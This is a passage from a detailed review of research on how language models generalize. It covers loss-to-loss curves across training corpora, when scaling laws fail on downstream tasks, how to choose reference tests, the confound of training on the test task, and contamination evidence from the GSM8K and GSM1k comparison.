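| Context length | 1,024, 2,048 and 3,076 tokens | 0.02 |
| Optimizer settings | Two schedules, two learning rates, two weight decays | 0.02 |
| Tokenizer | Vocabularies of about 128,000 and 50,000 tokens | 0.01 |

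The small effect of architecture is the most surprising, because two methods as different as Llama's and Mamba's could easily have done better on different kinds of text. Llama is a transformer, which uses every earlier token in its context to predict the next one. Mamba is a state-space model, which keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens and updates it with each new one.

Architecture does have some effect, though. On FineWeb-Edu, Llama and Mamba have the same reference loss, but Mamba's average test loss is 0.16 lower, and more than half of that difference comes from ARC-Easy. The gap is nearly the same for the smaller pair of models (4.36 for Llama and 4.18 for Mamba), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. On the Pile and C4, the larger Llama and Mamba models are within 0.03 of each other.

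Model size made no visible difference to the curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues varied the width of the networks and the number of layers, from 4 to 12 for Llama and from 8 to 24 for Mamba. Larger models had lower losses but stayed on the curve for their corpus. Context length, which is how much text a model can take in at once, also made no visible difference.

The optimizer is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tried two, Adam and AdamW, but most of the Adam runs failed to converge and they left those out. Their test of optimizer settings therefore compares only different settings for AdamW.

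The tokenizer also had little effect in their own models, but some 1.7-billion-parameter models that the creators of FineWeb had trained to compare corpora were well off the curve. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect the cause is weight tying, a fairly ordinary design choice in which a model uses the same table of numbers to represent each input token and to score each possible output token. Their own models used separate tables. They did not test this explanation, and the two sets of models also differ in size and training recipe.

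They also mention earlier work in which gradually adding layers to a network during training changed how its loss translated into accuracy. They therefore limit their conclusion to standard ways of training.

### Limits of the comparison

The study doesn't pair an ID test with an OOD test of the same task, as SquadShifts does with questions about Wikipedia and the same kind of question about product reviews. Its reference is web text and its tests are multiple-choice questions, so both the text and the task change. A corpus might therefore move the curve by making a model better at science questions in general, rather than better at coping with unfamiliar text.

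The evidence about corpora also comes from small models. The study includes released models with up to 20 billion parameters, but every model above 1.7 billion was trained on the Pile or its deduplicated copy. The larger models are some evidence that size and architecture matter little, but because none was trained on C4, we can't tell whether C4 and the Pile would still give different curves at that scale.

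The 6,000 checkpoints also amount to far fewer than 6,000 independent models, because hundreds can come from one configuration and neighbouring checkpoints in a run are nearly identical. They show the shape of each curve very clearly but provide less evidence of how much the curve would vary between runs.

None of the models had instruction training or reinforcement learning, which turn a pre-trained model into a chat assistant. Both can change how a model answers without making it better at predicting web text, so a curve fitted to models before that training may not fit them afterward.

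### When accuracy does not follow

Most users care about right answers, not the probability of the right answer. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) asked how often a model's loss on general text predicts its score on a downstream task, meaning a task that researchers use to test a model after pre-training. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study, whose models had learned from several corpora and saw solved examples in their prompts. They looked for a close fit to

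y = a × exp(c × x) + b,

where x is the loss on general text, y is the task score, and a, b and c are constants. The formula gives a straight line once the loss has gone through the exponential.

Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, fitted well. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- inverse, where scores got worse as loss improved
- nonmonotonic, where scores changed direction
- noisy, where scores rose but with a lot of scatter
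- trendless, where loss and score had no clear relationship
- breakthrough, where scores stayed flat and then rose steeply

Mayilvahanan and colleagues found smooth curves almost everywhere. Their result seems to contradict this one largely because the two groups measured different things.

Loss can follow a smooth curve even on breakthrough tasks. The probability of the right answer can rise steadily for a long time before it overtakes the wrong options, and accuracy stays near the level of guessing until then. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to predict error rates with their power law. On several tests it predicted too many errors for weak models, because the formula doesn't cap the error rate at the level of guessing. A breakthrough curve is fairly regular but not straight, and a researcher who has seen only the flat part can't tell when the rise will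 begin.

Inverse and trendless tasks are harder to reconcile. One possible cause is that the loss on the correct answer doesn't reflect how probability is divided among the wrong options. Suppose that, as a model trains, its probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 20%, while its probability for one wrong answer rises from 8% to 25%. The loss, which is what Mayilvahanan and colleagues measure, improves from 2.30 to 1.61, but the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one, so its accuracy on this question falls.

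The choice of tasks probably matters too. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used nine well-known multiple-choice tests, while the 46 tasks include some from BIG-Bench, a large collection of unusual problems. Results on nine familiar tests can't establish that curves are usually smooth for tasks in general.

The two studies mostly agree on the effect of the corpus. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another large public corpus. Both groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag when the reference was C4 text. When the reference was computer code, the C4 models seemed much better, even when their loss on the code was worse. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, RedPajama looked better with one reference and C4 with the other. So a corpus can put models on a different curve, but whether that curve is higher depends on the reference text.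 Mayilvahanan and colleagues repeated their comparisons with C4 in place of FineWeb-Edu and still found that the corpus mattered most. Both are web text, though, so this is a much weaker check than using code.

The details of a test can affect the trend as much as the model does. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in one study and followed a clean trend in the other, which used different models, different prompts and a different number of answer options. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study because its models covered only a narrow range of losses, but a trend was visible in the other, which covered a wider range. Some of the 28 irregular tasks may therefore look regular under better conditions, and Lourie and colleagues say their result describes current practice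 rather than a permanent limit.

A year later, *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead researcher, offered a way to combine the two findings. The team trained thousands of models with 4 to 268 million parameters on FineWeb-Edu alone, varying their size, shape and training settings at random. Each task had its own curve of accuracy against loss. Some curves were noisy, and some did not rise steadily. But on any one task, models with equal loss had similar accuracy, whatever their design.

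On this view, the corpus determines a curve for each task, and a model's loss determines its position on that curve. The curve may be too irregular to extrapolate, as Lourie and colleagues found in 2025, and still be the same for every model trained on that corpus, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues found. The 2026 study did not compare corpora, and relies on the earlier work for the claim that new data would break the pattern. Its models are also so small that many must score near chance on hard tests such as MMLU, where a shared flat line is weak evidence. ARC-Easy provides better evidence because small models do improve on it.

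### Larger models in 2026

No one appears to have repeated the whole set of experiments at a much larger scale, but several 2026 studies test parts of it. The closest is *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026), in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained models with 124 million, 700 million and 4.5 billion parameters and asked whether a change in training lowers the loss on all text equally or lowers it more on some texts than others.

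They compared models in three steps:

1. Train two models that differ in one respect, such as the optimizer.
2. Split new text into thousands of batches and record each model's loss on every batch.
3. Calculate how closely the two sets of losses match once the average difference between the models is removed. A score of 1 means that one model is better than the other by exactly the same amount on every batch.

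Six optimizers passed this test, scoring above 0.95 after the first 2,000 training steps. For example, on nearly every batch, a model trained with Muon, a recent optimizer, had a loss about 0.07 lower than one trained with Adam. Changing the attention mechanism and other internal parts of the network also gave high scores. Halving the network's width made little difference, but a network one twelfth as wide failed the test.

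Changing the corpus had a much larger effect. The researchers compared a model trained on FineWeb, a general web corpus, with models trained on other sources. For models trained on academic papers or code, the score never reached 0.95, even with the same optimizer and architecture. For C4, which is much closer to FineWeb, the score was fairly high for part of training but later declined.

This supports both the corpus claim and the model-design claim with a different method. Zhang and colleagues report their results in most detail for the 124-million-parameter models and say the larger ones led to the same conclusions. For models trained on FineWeb, agreement between different designs stayed high on C4 but was weaker on academic papers and code, so a model's design may matter more when the shift is large.

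Other work suggests that design can matter. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built Nexus, an optimizer meant to produce models with the same pre-training loss but better results on new tasks. An ordinary optimizer can settle on weights that are fairly good for web text, mathematics and code but far from the best weights for any of them. Nexus is meant to find weights that are close to the best for every source at once. At each step it makes several small trial updates, each on one randomly chosen source, and then passes their combined movement to a standard optimizer as the direction to follow.

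The 3-billion-parameter Nexus model had nearly the same pre-training loss as its baseline, but it improved accuracy by 15% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 4% on HumanEval, a programming test. Both models were trained on the same corpus, so these gains contradict the idea that equal loss on equal data means equal ability.

These results may not contradict the loss curves. The same model's loss on OOD text was only 0.012 lower than the ordinary model's, too small a difference to see on the plots of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. So two models can share a loss curve and still differ noticeably in how many problems they solve. This is probably the most serious limitation of using loss in place of accuracy.

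More ordinary choices can have a similar effect. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in weight decay, a setting that keeps a model's weights small during training. In three of five groups, some models with similar pre-training loss performed differently on downstream tasks. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares a wide 64-layer network with a narrow 256-layer one, both trained on the same 250 billion tokens. The wide network had a clearly lower training loss but did slightly worse on downstream tasks. The models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained themselves had at most 24 layers.

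The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that its developers compare with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3. In the first stage of training, downstream scores rose as loss fell. In the second stage, on a different mixture of data, models with lower final training loss had worse downstream scores. The developers suspect that the new mixture matched the tests poorly, which would make this another example of the corpus effect, this time within the training of a single system.

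For ordinary designs, the corpus still has the largest effect on the relationship between losses, and the evidence now covers models with up to a few billion parameters. The claim that design has no effect on accuracy at a given loss is less well supported than it was in 2025.

### Why the corpus matters here but not after fine-tuning

In the fine-tuning study, eleven models with different pre-training fell on one line, while here three corpora gave three curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues treat their results as complementary to those of Awadalla and colleagues, because they tested models zero-shot and Awadalla's trend for different architectures came from fine-tuned ones. This is probably the main reason the results differ, since fine-tuning trains every model on the same task, while a zero-shot model has only what it learned from its corpus.

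The tests also differ in how much a model needs to know beforehand. A SquadShifts question comes with a passage that contains the answer, so a model can do well without knowing anything about the subject. ARC-Easy and MMLU have no such passage, so a model must already know the science, and it learns more science from educational pages than from general web pages.

Differences in precision could also explain part of the contrast. The prediction errors in the fine-tuning study were large enough to hide a modest effect of the corpus. Loss is a much finer measure, and the matched models here differ only in their corpus.

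The corpora in the fine-tuning study may also have been too similar to separate the models. Brandfonbrener and colleagues estimated the lowest HellaSwag loss that models could reach with each of their six corpora. The estimates were between 2.08 and 2.12 for the four general-purpose corpora, 2.39 for a corpus of mathematical and scientific text, and 2.48 for one of computer code. The choice between general corpora therefore made little difference on that test. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because C4 and the Pile are both general corpora and still gave different results on HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy.

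The models trained on C4 and the Pile would still separate if HellaSwag were on one axis and ARC-Easy on the other, because each group does better than the other on one of the two tests. So the contrast between the two studies also doesn't arise only because one has general text on the horizontal axis and the other has a task.

Researchers could use the Llama models trained on C4, the Pile and FineWeb-Edu for the experiment that is still missing, comparing them on SquadShifts before and after fine-tuning them on SQuAD.

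## Choosing the reference test for a model trained on the web

A model trained on much of the web has no obvious in-distribution (ID) test, and the choice of reference can determine which models look robust. When Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4 and RedPajama, which corpus looked better for CoQA depended on the text they used as the reference.

In principle, an ID test for such a model would be a fresh sample of its training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes that data as a weighted mixture,

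P_pre = α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + … + α_M P_M,

where each P is a source, such as news or computer code, and each α is its share. Outsiders usually know neither the sources nor the shares. Even a perfect sample would consist mostly of ordinary text rather than questions with answers, so it would give a loss but no accuracy.

It is just as hard to be sure that a test is OOD. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain no typing errors, and then adding typing errors to the test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models, also uses altered text, partly because measuring robustness to natural shifts requires information about each model's training data. Synthetic shifts like these are weaker evidence about ordinary new text than natural shifts are.

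### Two references, two answers

Shi and colleagues showed how much the choice of reference test matters for image models. They compared 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC, the Flickr collection, and used ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. ImageNet already had a test set, but for YFCC they made one by holding out some of its images and labelling each with the ImageNet class mentioned in its caption.

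With ImageNet accuracy on the horizontal axis, the YFCC models are on the higher line at all but the lowest accuracies, which is the usual evidence that CLIP is more robust. If the horizontal axis is YFCC accuracy instead, with the same models and shifted test, the ImageNet models are mostly on the higher line.

The reversal happens because a model tends to do worse on a reference test that doesn't match its training data. The low reference score leads to a low prediction for the shifted test, which the model can easily exceed. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, the CLIP paper, had similarly observed that high effective robustness seemed to come from limiting how much training data a model gets from the reference distribution, with lower accuracy on that distribution as a result.

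Shi and colleagues' solution is to use both references at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two reference tests, then

logit(predicted OOD accuracy) = w_x × logit(x) + w_y × logit(y) + b,

and effective robustness is still the actual OOD accuracy minus the predicted one. The baseline is now a plane instead of a line.

In an invented example, w_x and w_y are both 0.5 and b is −0.3. Model A scores 80% on the first reference and 60% on the second, and model B scores 60% and 80%. Both score 64.5% on the shifted test. B looks more robust if we use only the first reference, because it matched A on the shifted test despite a lower reference score, and A looks more robust if we use only the second. The two-reference formula predicts 64.5% for both, so neither has any effective robustness.

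Fitting a plane requires models with many combinations of the two accuracies. Shi and colleagues therefore also trained models on subsets of the data and on mixtures of the two datasets in varying proportions. The table shows some of their results, with CIFAR-10 as the single reference in the first row and ImageNet in the others.

| Shifted test | Models trained on | Effective robustness, one reference | Effective robustness, two references | R², one reference | R², two references |
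|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | ImageNet | 3.91 | 0.56 | 0.981 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | YFCC | 1.69 | −0.16 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| ImageNet-R | YFCC | 3.44 | 1.07 | 0.879 | 0.965 |
| ImageNet-R | LAION | 9.48 | −0.65 | 0.216 | 0.982 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | LAION | 8.71 | −1.10 | 0.281 | 0.937 |
| ObjectNet | LAION | 4.24 | 1.77 | 0.849 | 0.906 |

These improvements are too large to be an artefact of adding a second predictor, which can never lower R² on the models in the fit. On CIFAR-10.2, the unexplained share of the variation falls from 1.9% to 0.4%. The plane also works fairly well for models outside the fit. For publicly released CLIP models trained on LAION, effective robustness falls from 38.9 points to −1.3 on ImageNet-Sketch and from 39.8 points to 7.5 on ImageNet-R, so some of the advantage remains on ImageNet-R.

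Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models generally have no more effective robustness than ordinary classifiers. Fang and Nguyen, with their colleagues, had concluded that CLIP's training data made it more robust. The measurements are compatible because the training data determine how well a model does on drawings compared with ImageNet photographs, and a second test drawn from that data can predict most of the difference.

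LAION contains millions of renditions, which makes the result for LAION less surprising. A test drawn from LAION probably contains some too, so the second reference test may partly measure the skill that ImageNet-R is meant to test. Shi and colleagues assume that the two reference tests are closer to each other than either is to the shifted test, and they acknowledge that the usual "OOD" tests may be less OOD for models trained on web data.

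The method also requires knowing what every model was trained on, which rules out most leading language models. Each additional corpus needs its own reference test and more models to fit the baseline. Shi and colleagues left language models for future work.

### Robustness without a claim about training data

Nguyen and colleagues had already offered a way around the problem. They agree that it is unclear what counts as ID for a model trained on generic web data, so they define robustness as the difference in accuracy between two related tests, such as ImageNet and ImageNet-Sketch. This definition does not depend on what the model was trained on. An ideal model would do equally well on both tests, since people can be as accurate on sketches as on photographs.

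Comparing a model's accuracy on two tests works for language too, when people find both tests about equally hard. Human readers lost at most three F1 points between SQuAD and any of the SquadShifts sets, while models lost an average of up to 17, depending on the set. That gap is a shortcoming of the models, whether or not their training data contained product reviews like those in SquadShifts.

YFCC models can lose less accuracy than ImageNet models between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 without being better at handling unfamiliar images in general. They may lose less because ImageNet is already somewhat unfamiliar to them. A pair of tests can measure how much accuracy a model loses under a particular change, but explaining why one model loses less than another requires some knowledge of how each was trained.

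### Language models that have practised for the test

Language models differ in how well they are prepared for a test, even when none of them has seen the questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about the tests during training. It distinguishes this from training on leaked test questions and doesn't consider it cheating. For example, Qwen's developers included instruction data in pre-training, and StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their training data to look more like question answering. The Gemma and Llama 3 developers chose their data mixtures partly by checking benchmark scores.

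Such practices began to appear in technical reports in late 2023. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore divided 56 base models, meaning models without chat training, into those trained before and after November 2023. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. To compare models trained with equal computing power, the researchers fitted

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N,

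where r is the accuracy of guessing, C is the amount of computation in pre-training, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The value of interest is θ, the average lead of newer models at equal computation.

They then fine-tuned every model on the same data and refitted the formula. For multiple-choice tests, they used about 100,000 training questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for mathematics, about 600,000 worked problems. The table shows the gap between newer and older models in percentage points.

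| Test | How the model answers | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Writes out a solution | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | Picks from listed options | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | Options not listed | 0.8 | – |
| ARC-Challenge | Picks from listed options | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | Options not listed | 0.1 | – |
| HellaSwag | Picks from listed options | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Options not listed | 1.2 | – |

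When the prompt doesn't list the options, the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The questions and correct answers are the same in both formats. If newer models had memorised the answers, they should be ahead in both, but they are clearly ahead only when they pick from a list. So they seem to be better at multiple choice rather than more knowledgeable. The difference remained even though the prompts included solved examples, with five for MMLU, ten for HellaSwag and 25 for ARC-Challenge.

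Suppose a researcher plots these models with MMLU, in its usual format, on the horizontal axis and HellaSwag, without listed options, on the vertical axis. At equal computation, newer models score about seven points higher on MMLU but almost the same on HellaSwag, so the older models appear to have higher effective robustness. If the researcher swaps the axes, the newer models appear more robust. Shi and colleagues found the same reversal, but here the cause is practice with a question format.

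Practice can also look like an effect of the pre-training corpus. Pythia models were trained on the Pile, which probably contains little text resembling the tests. Llama 2 was trained mostly on web data, and Qwen 1.5 on a mixture that included instructions. As released, the Qwen models were ahead on both MMLU and GSM8K, and every Pythia model was near chance. After the same fine-tuning, all three families improved with computation along similar curves. Someone who compared only the released models could have concluded that models learn nothing about MMLU's subjects from the Pile.

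Some bends in the trend may have the same cause. The older models scored at chance on MMLU until they reached about the pre-training computation of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. After these models were fine-tuned on 64,000 examples, accuracy began to rise at the scale of the 410-million-parameter Pythia. The R² of a straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of computation rose from 0.63 to 0.95.

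To check their method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave practice only to copies of the older models. The copies then scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' lead. When both groups received the full fine-tuning, the gap shrank to 0.6 points on each test. This shows that equal preparation can remove a difference known to come from practice. The experiment doesn't rule out that it also removes other differences, and fine-tuning on 600,000 worked problems could hide real differences in how well the original models handle unfamiliar mathematics.

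### The same practice for every model

Zhang and colleagues applied equal preparation much more widely in the ranking of 61 models on 24 benchmarks described earlier. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark on up to 50,000 examples, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. The table gives more of their results as Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

| Rankings compared | τ as released | τ after equal fine-tuning |
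|---|---|---|
| All pairs of the 24 benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| The two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Language understanding with question answering | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, with the other 23 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Loss on new text with benchmark scores | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Loss on one kind of new text with loss on another | 0.76 | 0.78 |

Before fine-tuning, even the two mathematics tests ranked many models differently. A reference test on a similar subject therefore may not predict accuracy on the other test well.

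Zhang and colleagues measured loss on Wikipedia, StackExchange and arXiv texts from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. Rankings by loss were already consistent before fine-tuning, which fits the smooth loss-to-loss curves of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. For base models, these rankings agreed well with benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. New general text may therefore be the best available reference for a base model trained on the web. It is a poor reference for instruction-trained models, for which τ was only 0.51, because instruction training tends to improve benchmark scores while making a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

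If rankings agree only after equal preparation, scatter in a plot of released models may come from unequal preparation rather than unequal robustness. A model far above the trend may have been trained less for the reference test or more for the shifted one. This could explain much of the disagreement between benchmarks in these 61 models.

But the preparation has to suit the question. Zhang and colleagues prepared the models for every test, so one of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' comparisons is more informative about unfamiliar tests. In that comparison, fine-tuning on the multiple-choice questions that accompany MMLU also closed the gap on HellaSwag, which is about everyday scenes. Practice with a format can therefore carry over to a different subject.

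Fine-tuning can also erase the robustness that researchers want to measure, as Andreassen and colleagues found for image models, and some models can lose more of it than others. If two lines merge after equal fine-tuning, the original gap could have come from unequal practice or from real robustness that the fine-tuning destroyed.

The choice of practice data matters too. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four sources. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the source. Their reinforcement-learning method instead rewards a model for giving the answer that most of its attempts agree on. Changing the method's one labelled example altered accuracy by less than 1%.

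They used this method to compare Qwen2.5-Math 7B with versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. According to the original papers, those versions were 27 points more accurate on average. When all the models were given the same preparation, the average gap nearly disappeared, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the output of a stronger model, kept a consistent lead. A gap that remains after equal preparation is better evidence of a lasting difference in ability.

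### A few factors behind many scores

Researchers can combine several tests instead of choosing one as the reference. The usual method is principal component analysis, which takes a table of models' benchmark scores and computes the weighted sum of scores, called a component, that captures the most variation between models. A second component captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on. If all benchmarks ranked the models in the same order and their scores rose at the same rate, one component would be enough.

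Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families, including several trained mainly on code. The benchmarks covered abilities including general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first component, roughly an average of all the scores, captured nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly to programming. Together, the three captured about 97%.

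To predict a new test, Ruan and colleagues use

logit(score) ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + a,

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three components, and the fit supplies the other numbers. This is close to Shi and colleagues' plane with more dimensions, except that the references are standard benchmarks rather than tests matched to each training set. It can therefore include models whose training data are secret.

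Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the accuracy of 30 stronger ones. It worked well on four tasks where accuracy seems to jump suddenly as models grow, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. Predictions from training computation alone were much worse, because model families differ in how much ability they gain from the same computation. The researchers also published their formulas before newer models such as Llama 3.1 405B came out, and predicted those models' scores accurately. Several scores together can therefore predict a new one even when the models were trained on different corpora.

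The corpus may still have an effect. Suppose models' scores on a typical benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points. If one component captures 80% of the variance, the remaining differences have a standard deviation of about 9 points (20 × √0.2). If three components capture 97%, it is about 3.5 points. Many effects of corpus and fine-tuning on effective robustness are no larger than that, so the remaining differences could easily include them.

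The size of the first component also depends on which models are in the table. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that this component is largely a stand-in for model size. A table that includes very small and very large models will produce a strong common factor on almost any set of tests, because the large models do better on all of them. Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates size, ability and measurement error. On results from a public leaderboard, it predicted scores on unseen tasks more accurately than a method based on principal components.

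Epoch AI, a research institute, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. It similarly warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks whose tested models have a wide range of release dates, because models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

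Such differences may explain why studies disagree about the number of factors. Ruan and colleagues cite one analysis in which a single factor explained 85% of the variation and another in which three factors explained 82%. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changes in the models under study and to overly narrow sets of benchmarks.

Another cause is that models are prepared differently for the tests. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the first component captured 70% of the variation among released models and 86% after equal fine-tuning. For the Qwen models alone, the share rose from 74% to 93%. Some of what looks like a second or third ability in released models may therefore be a difference in preparation.

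Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives an example from newer models. Its first component captured about half the variation in scores on benchmarks created since 2023. A weaker second component, barely distinguishable from noise, was high for models that were good at computer-based tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models with the highest values on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the article suggests that this pattern reflects the developer's priorities.

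The article offers two explanations for a dominant first component. Tests may all depend on one underlying ability, so that improving it raises every score. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. On a new kind of test, though, a common ability should carry over, while models with separate abilities would be weak until someone trained them for it.

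An unusual test that no developer had prepared for could help decide between the two. But outsiders don't know what data the models were trained on, which makes it hard to find such a test or to choose a reference test.

### Users get the model as released

The main objection to equal preparation is that most users don't fine-tune models. A clinic that asks a chat model to sort patient letters depends on what the model can do now. If one model sorts them worse than another because its developer never trained it on such a task, that difference still matters to the clinic.

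Zhang and colleagues accept that testing models as released is the right way to judge whether they are ready to use. They intend equal preparation for choosing a model to adapt, and point out that many organisations adapt models. But some companies make their models hard to fine-tune, so their customers have little use for a ranking by potential. Zhang and colleagues also argue that picking the benchmark closest to the intended use is less reliable than it seems, since no benchmark matches an application exactly and even benchmarks for the same skill rank models differently.

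The clinical test in Wang and Heckel's study shows why both measurements are useful. Models had to diagnose patients from their history, examination findings and test results. Base models did poorly at first, but after training on the test's own cases, the one model the study reports on was about as accurate as human doctors. The first result is the better guide for a hospital that plans to use the model immediately, but it would lead a hospital that could adapt the model to badly underestimate it.

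How useful task-specific training is to users also depends on the task. Few people ask a chat model to pick A, B, C or D, so a seven-point lead on MMLU that disappears when the options are not listed matters little to most users. But many people ask for help with mathematics, and a model trained on hundreds of thousands of worked problems is more useful to them, even if another model would have gained as much from the same training.

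Released models alone are a poor guide for comparing corpora or training methods, because differences in practice can put them on different lines. A fairer comparison would plot the models both as released and after light practice on the test format, with practice questions from an unrelated source. It would also use more than one reference test. For a buyer with a particular task and no plans to fine-tune, a sample of that task is a better test than any of these references.

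## Current models on newly written questions and later user prompts

A public test becomes a worse reference the longer it has been online, because its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models. One way to check for this is to write a second test by the same method and give both to the same models. Recht and colleagues did this for ImageNet, and Miller and colleagues did it for SQuAD. For prompted language models, the closest counterpart is a pair of school mathematics tests.

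### GSM8K and its remake

GSM8K, which OpenAI published in 2021, has 1,319 test problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 new problems without help from any language model. They called the new set GSM1k and matched it to GSM8K in three steps:

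1. They estimated the difficulty of the GSM8K problems by counting the calculations in each solution, and asked writers for new problems with the same spread. Each writer first saw three GSM8K problems of the requested length.
2. Reviewers checked the new problems, and other people solved them without seeing the intended answers. Conflicting answers and a final audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375.
3. They discarded another 170 so that the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models make more mistakes with large numbers.

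People could hardly tell the new problems from GSM8K problems. When shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The new problems were also no harder for people, since another group, given 15 minutes for each set, solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems and 4.4 new ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested 63 models with five solved GSM8K training problems in each prompt. They repeated the test with a second prompt, whose eight examples came from elsewhere. The table shows some of the results. A negative drop means the model did better on the new problems.

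| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop in points | Drop with the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Phi-2 | 56.6% | 50.4% | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Mixtral 8x22B Instruct | 87.2% | 84.6% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B RL | 18.7% | 21.7% | −3.1 | 6.4 |

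With the first prompt, the 63 pairs of scores fall close to a straight line about two points below the diagonal. The correlation is 0.996, which is so high partly because the scores range from 1% to 93%. Among the 28 models above 70% on GSM8K, the correlation is 0.94, and some models rank differently on the two tests. Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B trained for mathematics, is 12th on GSM8K and 20th on GSM1k. It scores two points higher than Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K but seven points lower on GSM1k.

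These language models lost two points on average, much less than the roughly 12 points most classifiers lost on ImageNetV2. A likely reason is that those classifiers learned mainly from ImageNet, while the language models learned from far more than GSM8K.

Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on the new problems. Models from the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families also did worse, but to a lesser extent. The strongest models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic lost little or no accuracy. A pattern across a family is better evidence than one model's drop, because that drop has a margin of error of about four points for a model that solves half the problems.

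The prompt also affects scores. DeepSeek-Math scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the first prompt and 76.0% with the second, probably because the scoring script rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. The average drop across the 63 models was 2.1 points with the first prompt and about 1.5 with the second. One version of Phi-3 Medium dropped 4.4 points with the first prompt but showed no drop with the second. Zhang and colleagues say the general pattern across families holds with either prompt, but the drop for any single model is less dependable.

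### How much of the drop is contamination?

A model that trained on GSM8K's test problems should give their text an unusually high probability. Zhang and colleagues measured this probability per character and compared it with each model's drop in accuracy. The rank correlation was 0.36, so models that gave the text a higher probability tended to drop more, though the relationship was weak.

Some models did not fit this pattern. Mixtral 8x22B assigned the test problems the lowest probability of any model, and its instruction-trained version assigned them the highest, yet their accuracy fell by similar amounts (2.0 and 2.6 points). Math-Shepherd's accuracy fell by one of the largest amounts, but it assigned the problems a fairly low probability. Its developers trained it with a second model that scores steps of reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this scoring leaked information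 about GSM8K's solutions. The Llemma models showed almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it, for example by keeping whichever checkpoint scores best.

The small drops among the strongest models do not show that their training data were clean. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 20% of the old problems, and solves all other problems, old or new, with accuracy a. Its drop is

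(0.2 + 0.8a) − a = 0.2 × (1 − a).

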